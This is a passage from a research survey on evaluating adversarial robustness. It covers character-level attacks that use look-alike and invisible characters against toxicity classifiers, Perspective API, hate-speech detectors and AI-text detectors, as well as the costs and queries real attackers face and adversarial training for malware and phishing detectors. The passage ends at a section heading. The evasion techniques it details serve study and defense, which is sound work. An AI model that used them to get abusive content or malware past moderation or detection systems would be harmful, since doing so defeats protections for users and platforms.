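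Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from a picture, avoids the need for a table. Boucher and colleagues rendered each sentence as an image and gave a translation system the text that OCR read from it. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered translation scores on unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR misread some letters. They created the attacked sentences without the defense, so the test may overstate how well OCR protects against an attacker who looks for characters it misreads.

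### The model or the pipeline

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attack's success depends on missing steps for cleaning the input text. They attacked classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar network. Their version of BERT removes accents automatically, but RoBERTa does not. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks. Each of the last three columns adds a cleaning step to the ones before it. TextBugger mostly imitates typos, DeepWordBug used look-alikes in this test, and ANTHRO is Le and colleagues' own attack.

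| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | Accents removed | Look-alikes replaced | Spelling corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 7 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 44 | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| TextBugger | 83 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| ANTHRO | 75 | 85 | 85 | 87 | 84 |

Removing the accents with software eliminates almost all of BERT's large robustness advantage over RoBERTa in VIPER's results. The 100% success rate therefore reflects the pipeline, the steps from stored text to output, more than what RoBERTa learned. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of zero-width characters, also traces the weakness to the stage that converts text to numbers.

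A weakness in any component of the deployed pipeline is real because an attacker can exploit it. But if the system removes accents before passing text to RoBERTa, testing RoBERTa alone understates the system's robustness. An evaluator can also overstate robustness by testing a system that cleans its input only with characters that the cleaning step covers. To avoid both errors, the evaluator can test the whole system and let the attacker search for characters missing from the cleaning step's tables.

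### Variants that people write

Real users alter words with spellings such as "dirrrty", "de-pres-sion" and "democRATs", and often want readers to notice the change. Few type Cyrillic letters into English insults. To build ANTHRO, Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 user-written variants from 18 million sentences, many of them from abusive comments.

They found the variants by sound. Their program gives each word a code that keeps its first letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. It treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". Two words count as variants if they have the same code and a small edit distance between them, such as "republican" and "republikan". The attack then substitutes variants for the words that most affect the classifier's output.

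Le and colleagues also checked how many of each attack's edits to offensive words occur in real comments. For Reddit, they checked edits to five words and counted only those that at least 50 people had used. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for edits to more than 3,000 words.

| Attack | Found on Reddit (%) | Found in news comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4 | 55.7 |
| TextBugger | 51.6 | 7.1 |
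| VIPER | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| DeepWordBug | 0 | 0.27 |

ANTHRO had an advantage because its variants came partly from Reddit and news comments. Even so, the figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug show that the success rates of these attacks are a poor measure of how a classifier handles ordinary abuse.

Readers chose ANTHRO's texts over TextBugger's for preserving the meaning and for looking human-written. TextBugger sometimes turned a word into a different one, such as "dumb" into "dub". The readers only compared the two attacks, so the result does not show how many of ANTHRO's texts kept their original label.

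Testing only with variants found online can also overstate robustness. On toxic comments, ANTHRO succeeded 72% of the time against BERT, but only 14% of the time against a classifier that takes sound codes as input instead of spelling. When the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, it succeeded against that classifier 86% of the time.

The ways users disguise words also differ between languages. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes Chinese activists who replace censored keywords with words that sound the same. The replacements can be ordinary words, so normalization and spelling correction may not change them.

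### Perspective after its updates

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, edited nine toxic phrases from Perspective's website by hand. Writing "st.upid" for "stupid" lowered one phrase's toxicity score from 86% to 2%. Perspective also gave "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 83%, which suggests that it relied heavily on individual words and would explain why disguising them worked so well.

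Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues repeated the edits a year later in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). They also tried their own attack, which removes all spaces and adds the word "love". The table shows average toxicity scores for the nine phrases.

| Version of the phrases | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85% | 94% |
| Hosseini and colleagues' edits | 14% | 72% |
| No spaces, "love" added | – | 34% |

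Google had evidently updated Perspective, and only one of the original edits still brought a score below 40%, Perspective's limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". The new attack brought all nine phrases below that limit. Re-testing Perspective with only the published examples would have overstated its robustness.

Le and colleagues later found that disguises selected by a search were much more effective than random ones, as is also true of typos. Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they disguised half of each sentence with random human-written variants. A search that combined ANTHRO and TextBugger lowered it to 0.12.

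*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) evaluated Perspective after another major update and still found serious shortcomings across several kinds of toxic language. The paper's benchmark focuses on meaning, however, so it doesn't show whether Perspective had become better at recognizing disguised words.

### Hate-speech detectors and a familiar attack

Gröndahl and colleagues also attacked seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research. Removing the spaces lowered the F1 scores of all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less, because a whole comment became one unknown word. The scores of two detectors that use short sequences of characters fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55. Adding "love" after removing the spaces is a good-word attack like those on spam filters, and it leaves "love" as the only word in the comment that a word-based detector can recognize.

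Some of these disguises are easy to undo. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers, lowered one word-based detector's score from 0.76 to 0.09. Training on examples of leetspeak raised it to 0.77, since the attack always made the same replacements. For the character-based detectors, the researchers removed all spaces from both the training and test texts, so that changes to the spacing could not affect the answer. This lowered the F1 score on ordinary text by at most 0.03.

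### Detectors of AI-written text

Look-alike letters have become a standard test for detectors of AI-written text. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), replacing every "e" and "a" with a Cyrillic look-alike reduced the share of AI-written text that one detector caught to 0.26%. *SilverSpeak* (2024) tested seven detectors on five datasets and could make every detector's verdicts almost unrelated to whether a person or a model wrote the text.

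*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) made such tests easier to compare with a benchmark of more than six million AI-generated texts and 11 attacks, including look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt. *RAID* sets each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts, because a detector could otherwise catch more AI-generated texts simply by flagging more human-written texts as well.

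*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition based on RAID. The two winning teams caught 97.7% of the AI-written texts, including those altered by attacks. Across the competition, detection rates were lowest for look-alike characters (49.2%), followed by paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%). Entrants had the code that generated the attacks, but the organizers note that look-alikes are still hard to resist without cleaning the text first.

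That ranking can mislead a buyer. A table of look-alike characters could undo most of the hardest attack before the text reaches the detector, but no simple cleaning step reverses a paraphrase. The paraphrase result is therefore a better measure of the detector itself. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026) describes a detector that cleans the text before passing it to the model.

Detectors without one remain vulnerable. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), replacing 5% of characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of AI-written texts past a RoBERTa detector. Replacing 20% let 41% through, and replacing more made no further difference. The much stronger result from 2020 may partly reflect the choice of letters, since that study found that replacing vowels was more effective than replacing consonants.

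### Current language models

Newer language models can sometimes recognize look-alike characters and restore the originals. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (May 2026) reports that popular models do this for many look-alikes. The researchers still found some that people could read and the models could not, including a version of the digit 7 that Google's Gemini failed to identify.

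They found these characters by asking the models about them directly and keeping the ones the models did not recognize. This shows that gaps exist, but not how often a disguised comment would get past a moderator, because a moderation model sees the whole sentence and may be able to guess a missing letter from the words around it. Measuring how often that happens would require running disguised comments through the complete moderation system. The language model testing tool garak already includes a test with all four kinds of edit from *Bad Characters*.

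## What a real attacker wants, knows and can afford

An altered input can be valid and still be one that no attacker would make, because an easier attack exists or because the attacker could not find the input or lacks the resources to produce it. Many evaluations assume that changes must go unnoticed, that the attacker sees the model's scores or gradients and can query it freely, and that fooling the model is enough for the attack to succeed.

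### Whether changes must go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker needs a completely undetectable change, and found no compelling example. A spammer needs a message that gets through and delivers an advertisement. Some spammers create the whole message from scratch, for instance as a picture of text, so there is no original to compare it with. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still states the common view that adversarial text has to be imperceptible, so that people do not easily notice the change.

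In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied this criticism to text research. They argue that researchers who study security should test their attacks on security tasks and pursue the goals of real attackers. They collected suitable datasets in a benchmark, Advbench, and wrote a simple attack based on heuristic rules, which they found more practical than earlier methods.

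*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, makes the opposing argument that conspicuous changes such as invalid words and syntax errors are unlikely to work against a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. This is a good argument where a moderator reads each text before publication. It is weaker for spam filters, because a filter that blocked every misspelled message would block a lot of legitimate mail. Many users also disguise offensive words in ways that they want readers to notice.

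Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Once attackers use a conspicuous method repeatedly, the defender can collect examples and train on them, as researchers did with leetspeak. An evaluation that allows only imperceptible changes overstates a spam filter's robustness, at least until the filter's owner responds to conspicuous attacks. An evaluation that allows every kind of change can understate the robustness of a system with human moderators.

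The need for stealth can also depend on who is nearby. A hidden command to a voice assistant has to sound innocent only if someone is listening, and then the assistant's spoken reply may reveal the attack anyway.

### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for evidence of adversarial examples outside research. The database then had more than 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" found two, and "adversarial machine learning" found six.

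They also examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check screenshots of web pages for logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. The pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once:

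- 25 changed the style of the company's name.
- 23 blurred the logo.
- 20 cropped parts of the page.
- 16 left out the company's name.

Phishers have used such tricks against text recognition for decades, and none of them requires a gradient.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would keep that page out of the sample. It is also very hard to tell from a finished page how someone designed it. In the slides for their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

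Cost may explain why attackers prefer simple methods. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says in a discussion quoted in the paper that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not the optimization. Berlin also asks why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when more common attacks already get past its detectors.

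*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more practical threat.

### Scores, labels and queries

An attacker who sees the detector's scores can tell whether a change helped even when the detector still catches the input. Suppose a detector flags files that score above 0, and a malicious file scores 1.2. The attacker has 20 possible edits, of which three lower the score by 0.5 each and 17 raise it by 0.1 each. The attacker tests each edit once, combines the three that lower the score, and evades detection on the 21st query.

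If the detector returns only a label, the first 20 queries all return "malicious" and do not show which edits help. Applying all 20 edits at once also fails, because it raises the score to 1.4. Only one of the 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 edits works, so trying them in random order takes about 570 queries on average. This helps explain why two attacks on Android detectors did about as well as random choice in McFadden and colleagues' label-only tests.

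The same three edits still evade the detector when its scores are hidden, and an attacker may find them by training a substitute model and searching for edits that evade the substitute. A test that allows few queries and returns only labels can therefore overstate a system's robustness to someone with a good substitute. Robustness to outsiders can be understated if the test allows unlimited queries and returns full scores.

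In some systems even the label is hard to obtain. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's four layers of defense against spam. The first checks for automated activity, and so blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time. The second checks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behavior, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack.

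A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer of defense was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, or ask the user to solve a puzzle or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. An evaluation that gives the attacker immediate, reliable answers from the content classifier leaves out most of these obstacles.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of what an attack costs. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned scores, and four teams evaded all seven with every page.

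| Place | Queries | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Automated, probably little human effort |

The winners used the fewest queries but were the last to finish, at 42 days. That figure overstates their work because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did, but their method also required detailed knowledge of web pages. An attacker who can easily make more queries might well prefer the approach that came fourth.

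Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that 27% did not mention economics. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures left out human work.

### Budgets in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replaced the usual distance budget with a monetary one. They argue that imperceptibility makes little sense for payment records. For example, a fraudster can put a cost on switching the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, but there is no way to say whether that is a small change.

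If c(x, x*) is the cost of changing record x into x*, and g(x*) is what the attacker gains if x* evades detection, the attacker's profit is

u(x*) = g(x*) − c(x, x*).

Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost. A rational attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some minimum τ, which is zero for someone content to break even. When the changes to a record x do not affect the gain g(x), the attacker can spend up to g(x) − τ on them, so each record has its own budget.

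In an example from Kireev and colleagues' slides, a detector flags a $267 payment as fraud but accepts it when the recipient's email address is at gmail.com instead of epfl.ch. Suppose that a new address costs the fraudster $2, a different type of card another $20, and that the fraudster keeps the whole payment. The table compares this payment with two invented ones that also need a different type of card.

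| Payment | Changes needed | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $267 | Email address | $2 | $265 |
| $267 | Email address and card | $22 | $245 |
| $15 | Email address and card | $22 | −$7 |

An evaluator who sets a $10 budget for every payment overstates robustness, because that budget excludes the second attack, which is highly profitable. Raising the budget to $30 also counts the third attack, which loses money, so the evaluator understates robustness. Comparing each attack's cost with its gain avoids both errors.

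Kireev and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 payments and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. They assumed a bot's owner could buy older accounts, likes and retweets on illegal markets. Their attack needs the model's scores. At each step it makes the change that moves the score furthest towards the desired answer per dollar. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three kinds of model. The fixed budgets were $10 and $30 for payments and $1,000 and $10,000 for accounts.

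| Data | Lower fixed budget | Higher fixed budget | Cost no more than gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 45.3 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 68.2 |
| Twitter accounts | 80.2 | 85.4 | 21.6 | 87.0 |

Most of the attacks on the bot detectors would cost more than they earned, so a test without a cost limit greatly understates how well the detectors resist profit-seeking attackers. Fraud, however, remained worthwhile, with an average profit of about $10 to $125 from a successful attack with a fixed budget, depending on the model.

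Costs also affect the choice of defense. The simplest defense, ignoring every feature that the attacker could buy, lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% for Twitter accounts, but from 75.5% to 68.5% for payments. On a third dataset, of home loans, hardening with the same budget for every applicant gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers and sometimes increased their profit. Setting each applicant's budget according to the possible gain worked better.

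All these results depend on the estimated costs and gains. A defender can safely underestimate the costs, because a model that resists a cheaper attack also resists a more expensive one. Overestimating them makes the evaluation overstate robustness. Kireev and colleagues also treated the features an attacker can change as independent, which ignores possible side effects.

To account for conspicuous changes, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. If a conspicuous change gives the $267 payment a 30% chance of being blocked later, the expected gain falls to about $187. The attack is still worth making, but an evaluation that allows only imperceptible changes would leave it out.

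### The file-type classifier in Gmail

Sometimes a real attacker could easily compute gradients. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail checks attachments. Running the most advanced malware detectors on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One program it uses to identify file types is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google that reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file.

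If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file can go to a scanner that does not specialize in PDFs, so the attacker never has to fool the PDF scanner. Gmail used the same parameters as the public version of Magika, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients to find the most influential bytes. When they ignored file formats, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files. They then restricted the attack to bytes that can change without affecting how the file works, such as those in comments. On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more bytes the attack always succeeded.

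Getting malware through Gmail was harder. The researchers had Gmail's permission and sent files only to themselves. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. They also had to fool older file-type detectors and remove the file's extension, because Gmail uses extensions to block some files and route others. The altered PDF reached their second account and opened normally on Ubuntu. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension to open the file.

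This was a single demonstration, and the 90% figure is for fooling Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail. A test of Magika alone leaves out Gmail's other checks, so it would understate Gmail's robustness. An attacker can keep the file from reaching the PDF scanner, so testing only that scanner would overstate Gmail's robustness.

The researchers then tried to protect Gmail while keeping a version of Magika public. Retraining the private model from a different random start lowered the success rate of ten-byte attacks to 35%, but attackers could regain most of that success by training several substitute models and fooling them all at once. Changing which bytes the model reads failed for the same reason. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to 97%, and attacks that changed more than ten bytes still succeeded almost every time.

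The defense that worked best scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and a secret key before the model processes them. More rounds made the file types too hard for the model to learn. Without the key, an attacker cannot predict how a changed byte will affect the model's input. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models, trained with other keys, succeeded only about 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

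Part of the improvement comes from giving the attacker less information, since the original attack used the model's exact parameters. The 50-byte limit is also somewhat arbitrary. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file, and they acknowledge a determined attacker could change more than 50. Changing enough bytes sometimes fooled the defended model even when the new values were random.

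## Training defenses on unrealistic examples

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and realistic ones can be slow to produce. Tong and colleagues tested whether impossible examples could replace them for PDF detectors, and found that this worked much better when the training attack did not change conserved features.

### Three domains compared

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about text, botnet traffic and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They first measured how long each attack takes to produce one example.

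| Domain | Attack | Treated as realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

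AIMED is a genetic algorithm that modifies Windows files and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still works. At these speeds, PGD generates 1,500 examples in three seconds, while AIMED takes about 19 hours. For text and botnets, the realistic attacks are less than eight times slower than the unrealistic ones, which makes them practical for many defenders. Unrealistic attacks can also be slow. MoEvA2 takes almost as long as AIMED, although its feature vectors may not correspond to any program.

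In each domain, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of a model on realistic examples and another on the same number of unrealistic ones, then tested both against a realistic attack. The training methods differed by domain. The text model, a smaller version of BERT, trained once on ordinary texts and then four times on attacked texts. The botnet detection network received new attacked records throughout its training. For malware, the researchers attacked 1,500 files, added the results to the training data and retrained a random forest once. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

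| Data and test attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 (PGD) | 95.2 |

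Gradient training worked as well as realistic training for botnets, and on the Virut data it reduced ordinary performance less. The area under the ROC curve fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with gradient training (PGD) and to 71.9% with realistic training (FENCE). The Neris results are the strongest evidence, because every attack there succeeded against the original model. But the researchers report robust accuracy only against FENCE, which uses the model's gradients, so a search that doesn't need them might still succeed.

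For Windows malware, the gain from PGD was about six of the 1,069 test files. Training on MoEvA2 examples slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 75.8% when the attack had to satisfy rules about the features and 75.4% when it did not. Satisfying the rules was therefore not enough to make the examples useful.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried four times as many unrealistic examples for text and malware, without further benefit. They concluded that if such examples do not help on a small scale, they never will, which is a lot to infer from a fourfold increase. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024), because they found that more attacked examples can make Android detectors considerably more robust. They also criticize the use of simple retraining. In their own experiments, realizable examples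 improved robustness only under conditions that depended on the model and its features.

### Direction and size of the changes

To explain their results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks change the same input. They measured direction by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, and size by what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn),

where D is distance, x is the original, x̂ is the attacked version, and x_nn is the nearest example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class.

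| Data | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They concluded that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. Direction and size distinguish Windows malware from the other two domains, but they don't explain why training worked completely for botnets and only partly for text. Unrealistic and realistic examples were about equally similar in direction in both domains, and their sizes matched more closely for text than for the Neris or Virut botnets.

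Part of the problem may be where the researchers measured the changes to text. They used the model's last layer, where any attack that changes the answer has to move the text's representation towards the other class. Two attacks can look alike there even if they edit the text very differently.

Shared features better explain the botnet result. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent through port 443, and FENCE substantially changed only one other feature. Training on PGD examples can make a detector rely less on this feature, which blocks FENCE's main way of evading it, even if the rest of the PGD record is impossible.

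The malware experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. A random forest has no gradient, so the researchers ran PGD against a substitute neural network, and the resulting changes were tiny. The examples may have failed because they were impossible, because the changes were too small, or because they targeted a different model. The average size of AIMED's changes is also doubtful. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, and 0 for AIMED. The two entries are probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files account for most of AIMED's average.

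### Realistic synonyms and unrealistic typos

The labels in the text experiment are questionable. Dyrmishi and colleagues call synonym swaps realistic and typos unrealistic, partly because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful typo-based examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. This shows that software can easily undo typos, which matters if a spelling checker runs before the classifier, but it doesn't show which examples are realistic. Real users make typos all the time, and human audits have found that many of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning.

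The experiment is better evidence about whether training on one kind of edit protects against another than about realism. On Rotten Tomatoes, training on TextFooler raised robust accuracy against PWWS from 12.2% to 27.5%, while training on typos raised it only to 19.6%. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words, so one would expect this result even if neither attack were realistic. The researchers did not run the reverse test, training on word replacements and attacking with typos.

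Some of the improvement may also be undesirable, because training on swaps that change the correct label, such as "baffling" for "riveting", teaches the model to ignore words that should affect its answer.

### Broken programs that make good training data

Results for malware detectors that read raw bytes show that training examples do not have to be working programs. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues report that making one working example takes an average of 908 seconds if the attack replaces instructions and 487 seconds if it moves code around. They estimate that training the best earlier model would take 174 days of processor time. That model came from *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, in which Lucas, Pai and colleagues found that training on some kinds of attack can also improve robustness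 to others.

The faster method, GreedyBlock, changes bytes to mislead the detector without trying to keep the file executable. An older version that changed random bytes was fast, but it gave much less robustness than training on working examples and also lowered accuracy on ordinary files. GreedyBlock imitates the real attacks more closely and discourages the network from depending on a few bytes.

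Against attacks that produce working programs, the new detectors were on average 54% more robust than those from earlier work. They were also 7% more accurate on ordinary files and needed 91% less computation. The method could reduce the strongest attack's success rate from as much as 100% to below 20%, while the detector still caught over 95% of unmodified malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

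This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Windows result from Dyrmishi and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each attack the same number of examples, which removes the main advantage of a fast attack, whereas a defender usually has a fixed amount of computing time. Speed alone doesn't explain GreedyBlock's success, because the older version was also fast. GreedyBlock's closer imitation of real attacks probably made much of the difference.

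### Reinforcement learning on sandbox reports

A defender can also limit training to changes that a program could produce, without building the programs. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues did this in *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) for a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads a sandbox report listing the files, registry keys, commands and system functions a program used while running.

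Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which changes evade the detector. The agent can add or replace entries in a report but cannot remove any. It also cannot replace system functions, because that might break the malware. If it renames a file, it changes the name everywhere in the report. The detector then trains on the original and altered reports, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

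To test the result, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch against the hardened detector. The table gives the agent's success rate in percent on held-out malware. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous.

| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Gradient attack | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 |

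Accuracy on unmodified reports stayed at about 99% in all three cases. Running every altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment, while editing the reports took 45 hours. The researchers argue that a defender needs only reports that real programs could produce, and they checked a handful of program runs by hand to confirm that the changes were possible.

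The new agent had to find its own strategy, so this was a better test than reusing old examples. But it could make only the kinds of change the detector had seen in training, so the 0% figure may overstate robustness to an attacker with other options. The malware also came from only three families, and the researchers ran it without an internet connection.

### Variety and new transformations

McFadden and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker gains new options. They first hardened seven Android detectors for 15 rounds with either REPLICANT or Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. In both cases, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and used the same code fragments. The table shows the average results in percent.

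| Training attack | Success of REPLICANT | Success of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | F1 score on ordinary apps, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4 | 35.6 | 77.3 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 | 74.8 |

Testing the detectors in the second row only with the attack used to train them would overstate their robustness. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two training methods to how varied the examples are. The older attack always picks the fragments with the largest effect, so its examples resemble one another. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on every combination that evades it. Realism does not explain the difference, because both attacks use the same fragments.

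The protection depended heavily on which fragments the defender had. When the researchers hardened the detectors with half of the fragments and gave the attacker the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker could use all the fragments. Against detectors hardened on the older attack, the same change raised its success rate from 49.5% to 96.1%. As in the earlier REPLICANT experiments, these figures come from feature vectors, so the success rates could be lower if some of the apps don't work.

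Routine updates can also weaken a hardened detector. Over three years of monthly updates with ordinary new apps, a fixed white-box attacker's success rate averaged 19.4%, compared with 0.1% without updates. Adding attacked versions of the new malware to each update kept the average success rate at 0.6% and preserved nearly all of the updates' benefit on ordinary apps. The attacker did not learn from the updated detectors, so a real attacker who kept adapting would probably do better.

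### Transfer between gradient attacks and real programs

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested whether a defense against PGD also works against MalGuise, which rewrites real Windows programs, and vice versa. The detector converts each file to an image and adapts every month to new malware, using older labelled files and a few hundred recent ones. The table gives average results in percent, with PGD using the larger of two budgets.

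| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unmodified malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD, small budget | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD, large budget | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on recent files | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and recent files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training a detector against either PGD or MalGuise does not make it robust to the other. PGD succeeded 100% of the time against the MalGuise-trained detectors, but this may not reveal a weakness that attackers could use, because PGD can change every pixel and most of the resulting images would not correspond to a working program. Training on PGD gave no reliable protection against MalGuise, which produces programs intended to work. But MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time without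 any defense, and the results varied by several percentage points from month to month, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from PGD training.

Realistic training also took less time and did less harm to detection of ordinary malware when the researchers attacked only the recent files. Attacking the older files as well took most of the 18.4 hours and cut that detection by more than half, but reduced MalGuise's success by only about two percentage points.

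A defense against gradient attacks can even make real attacks easier. In *Q-MALDetect*, El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026) studied a detector for Linux programs that combines an ordinary neural network with a simulated quantum circuit. In front of the detector they put an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's image and rebuilds it, which can remove small disturbances. The success rate of PGD, a gradient attack, fell from 52.3% to 27.3%. But the success rate of an attack that inserts instructions with no effect into the program and then repairs the file rose from 32.9% to 39.7%.

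El Maouaki and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder made the detector concentrate on the part of the file that holds the code, where the attack inserts its instructions. This part's share of the detector's measured attention rose from 35.2% to 45.7%. The test included only 100 malicious files, and successful attacks rose by at most about seven files, so the increase needs confirmation. The researchers checked the structure of the rebuilt malware but ran only rebuilt harmless programs.

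They also hardened the detector on a mixture of PGD examples and rebuilt programs. This lowered PGD's success rate to 5.7% and the instruction attack's to 9.0%. They did not train on each kind separately, so the experiment does not show how much the PGD examples helped the detector resist the instruction attack.

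## Robustness guarantees over realizable changes

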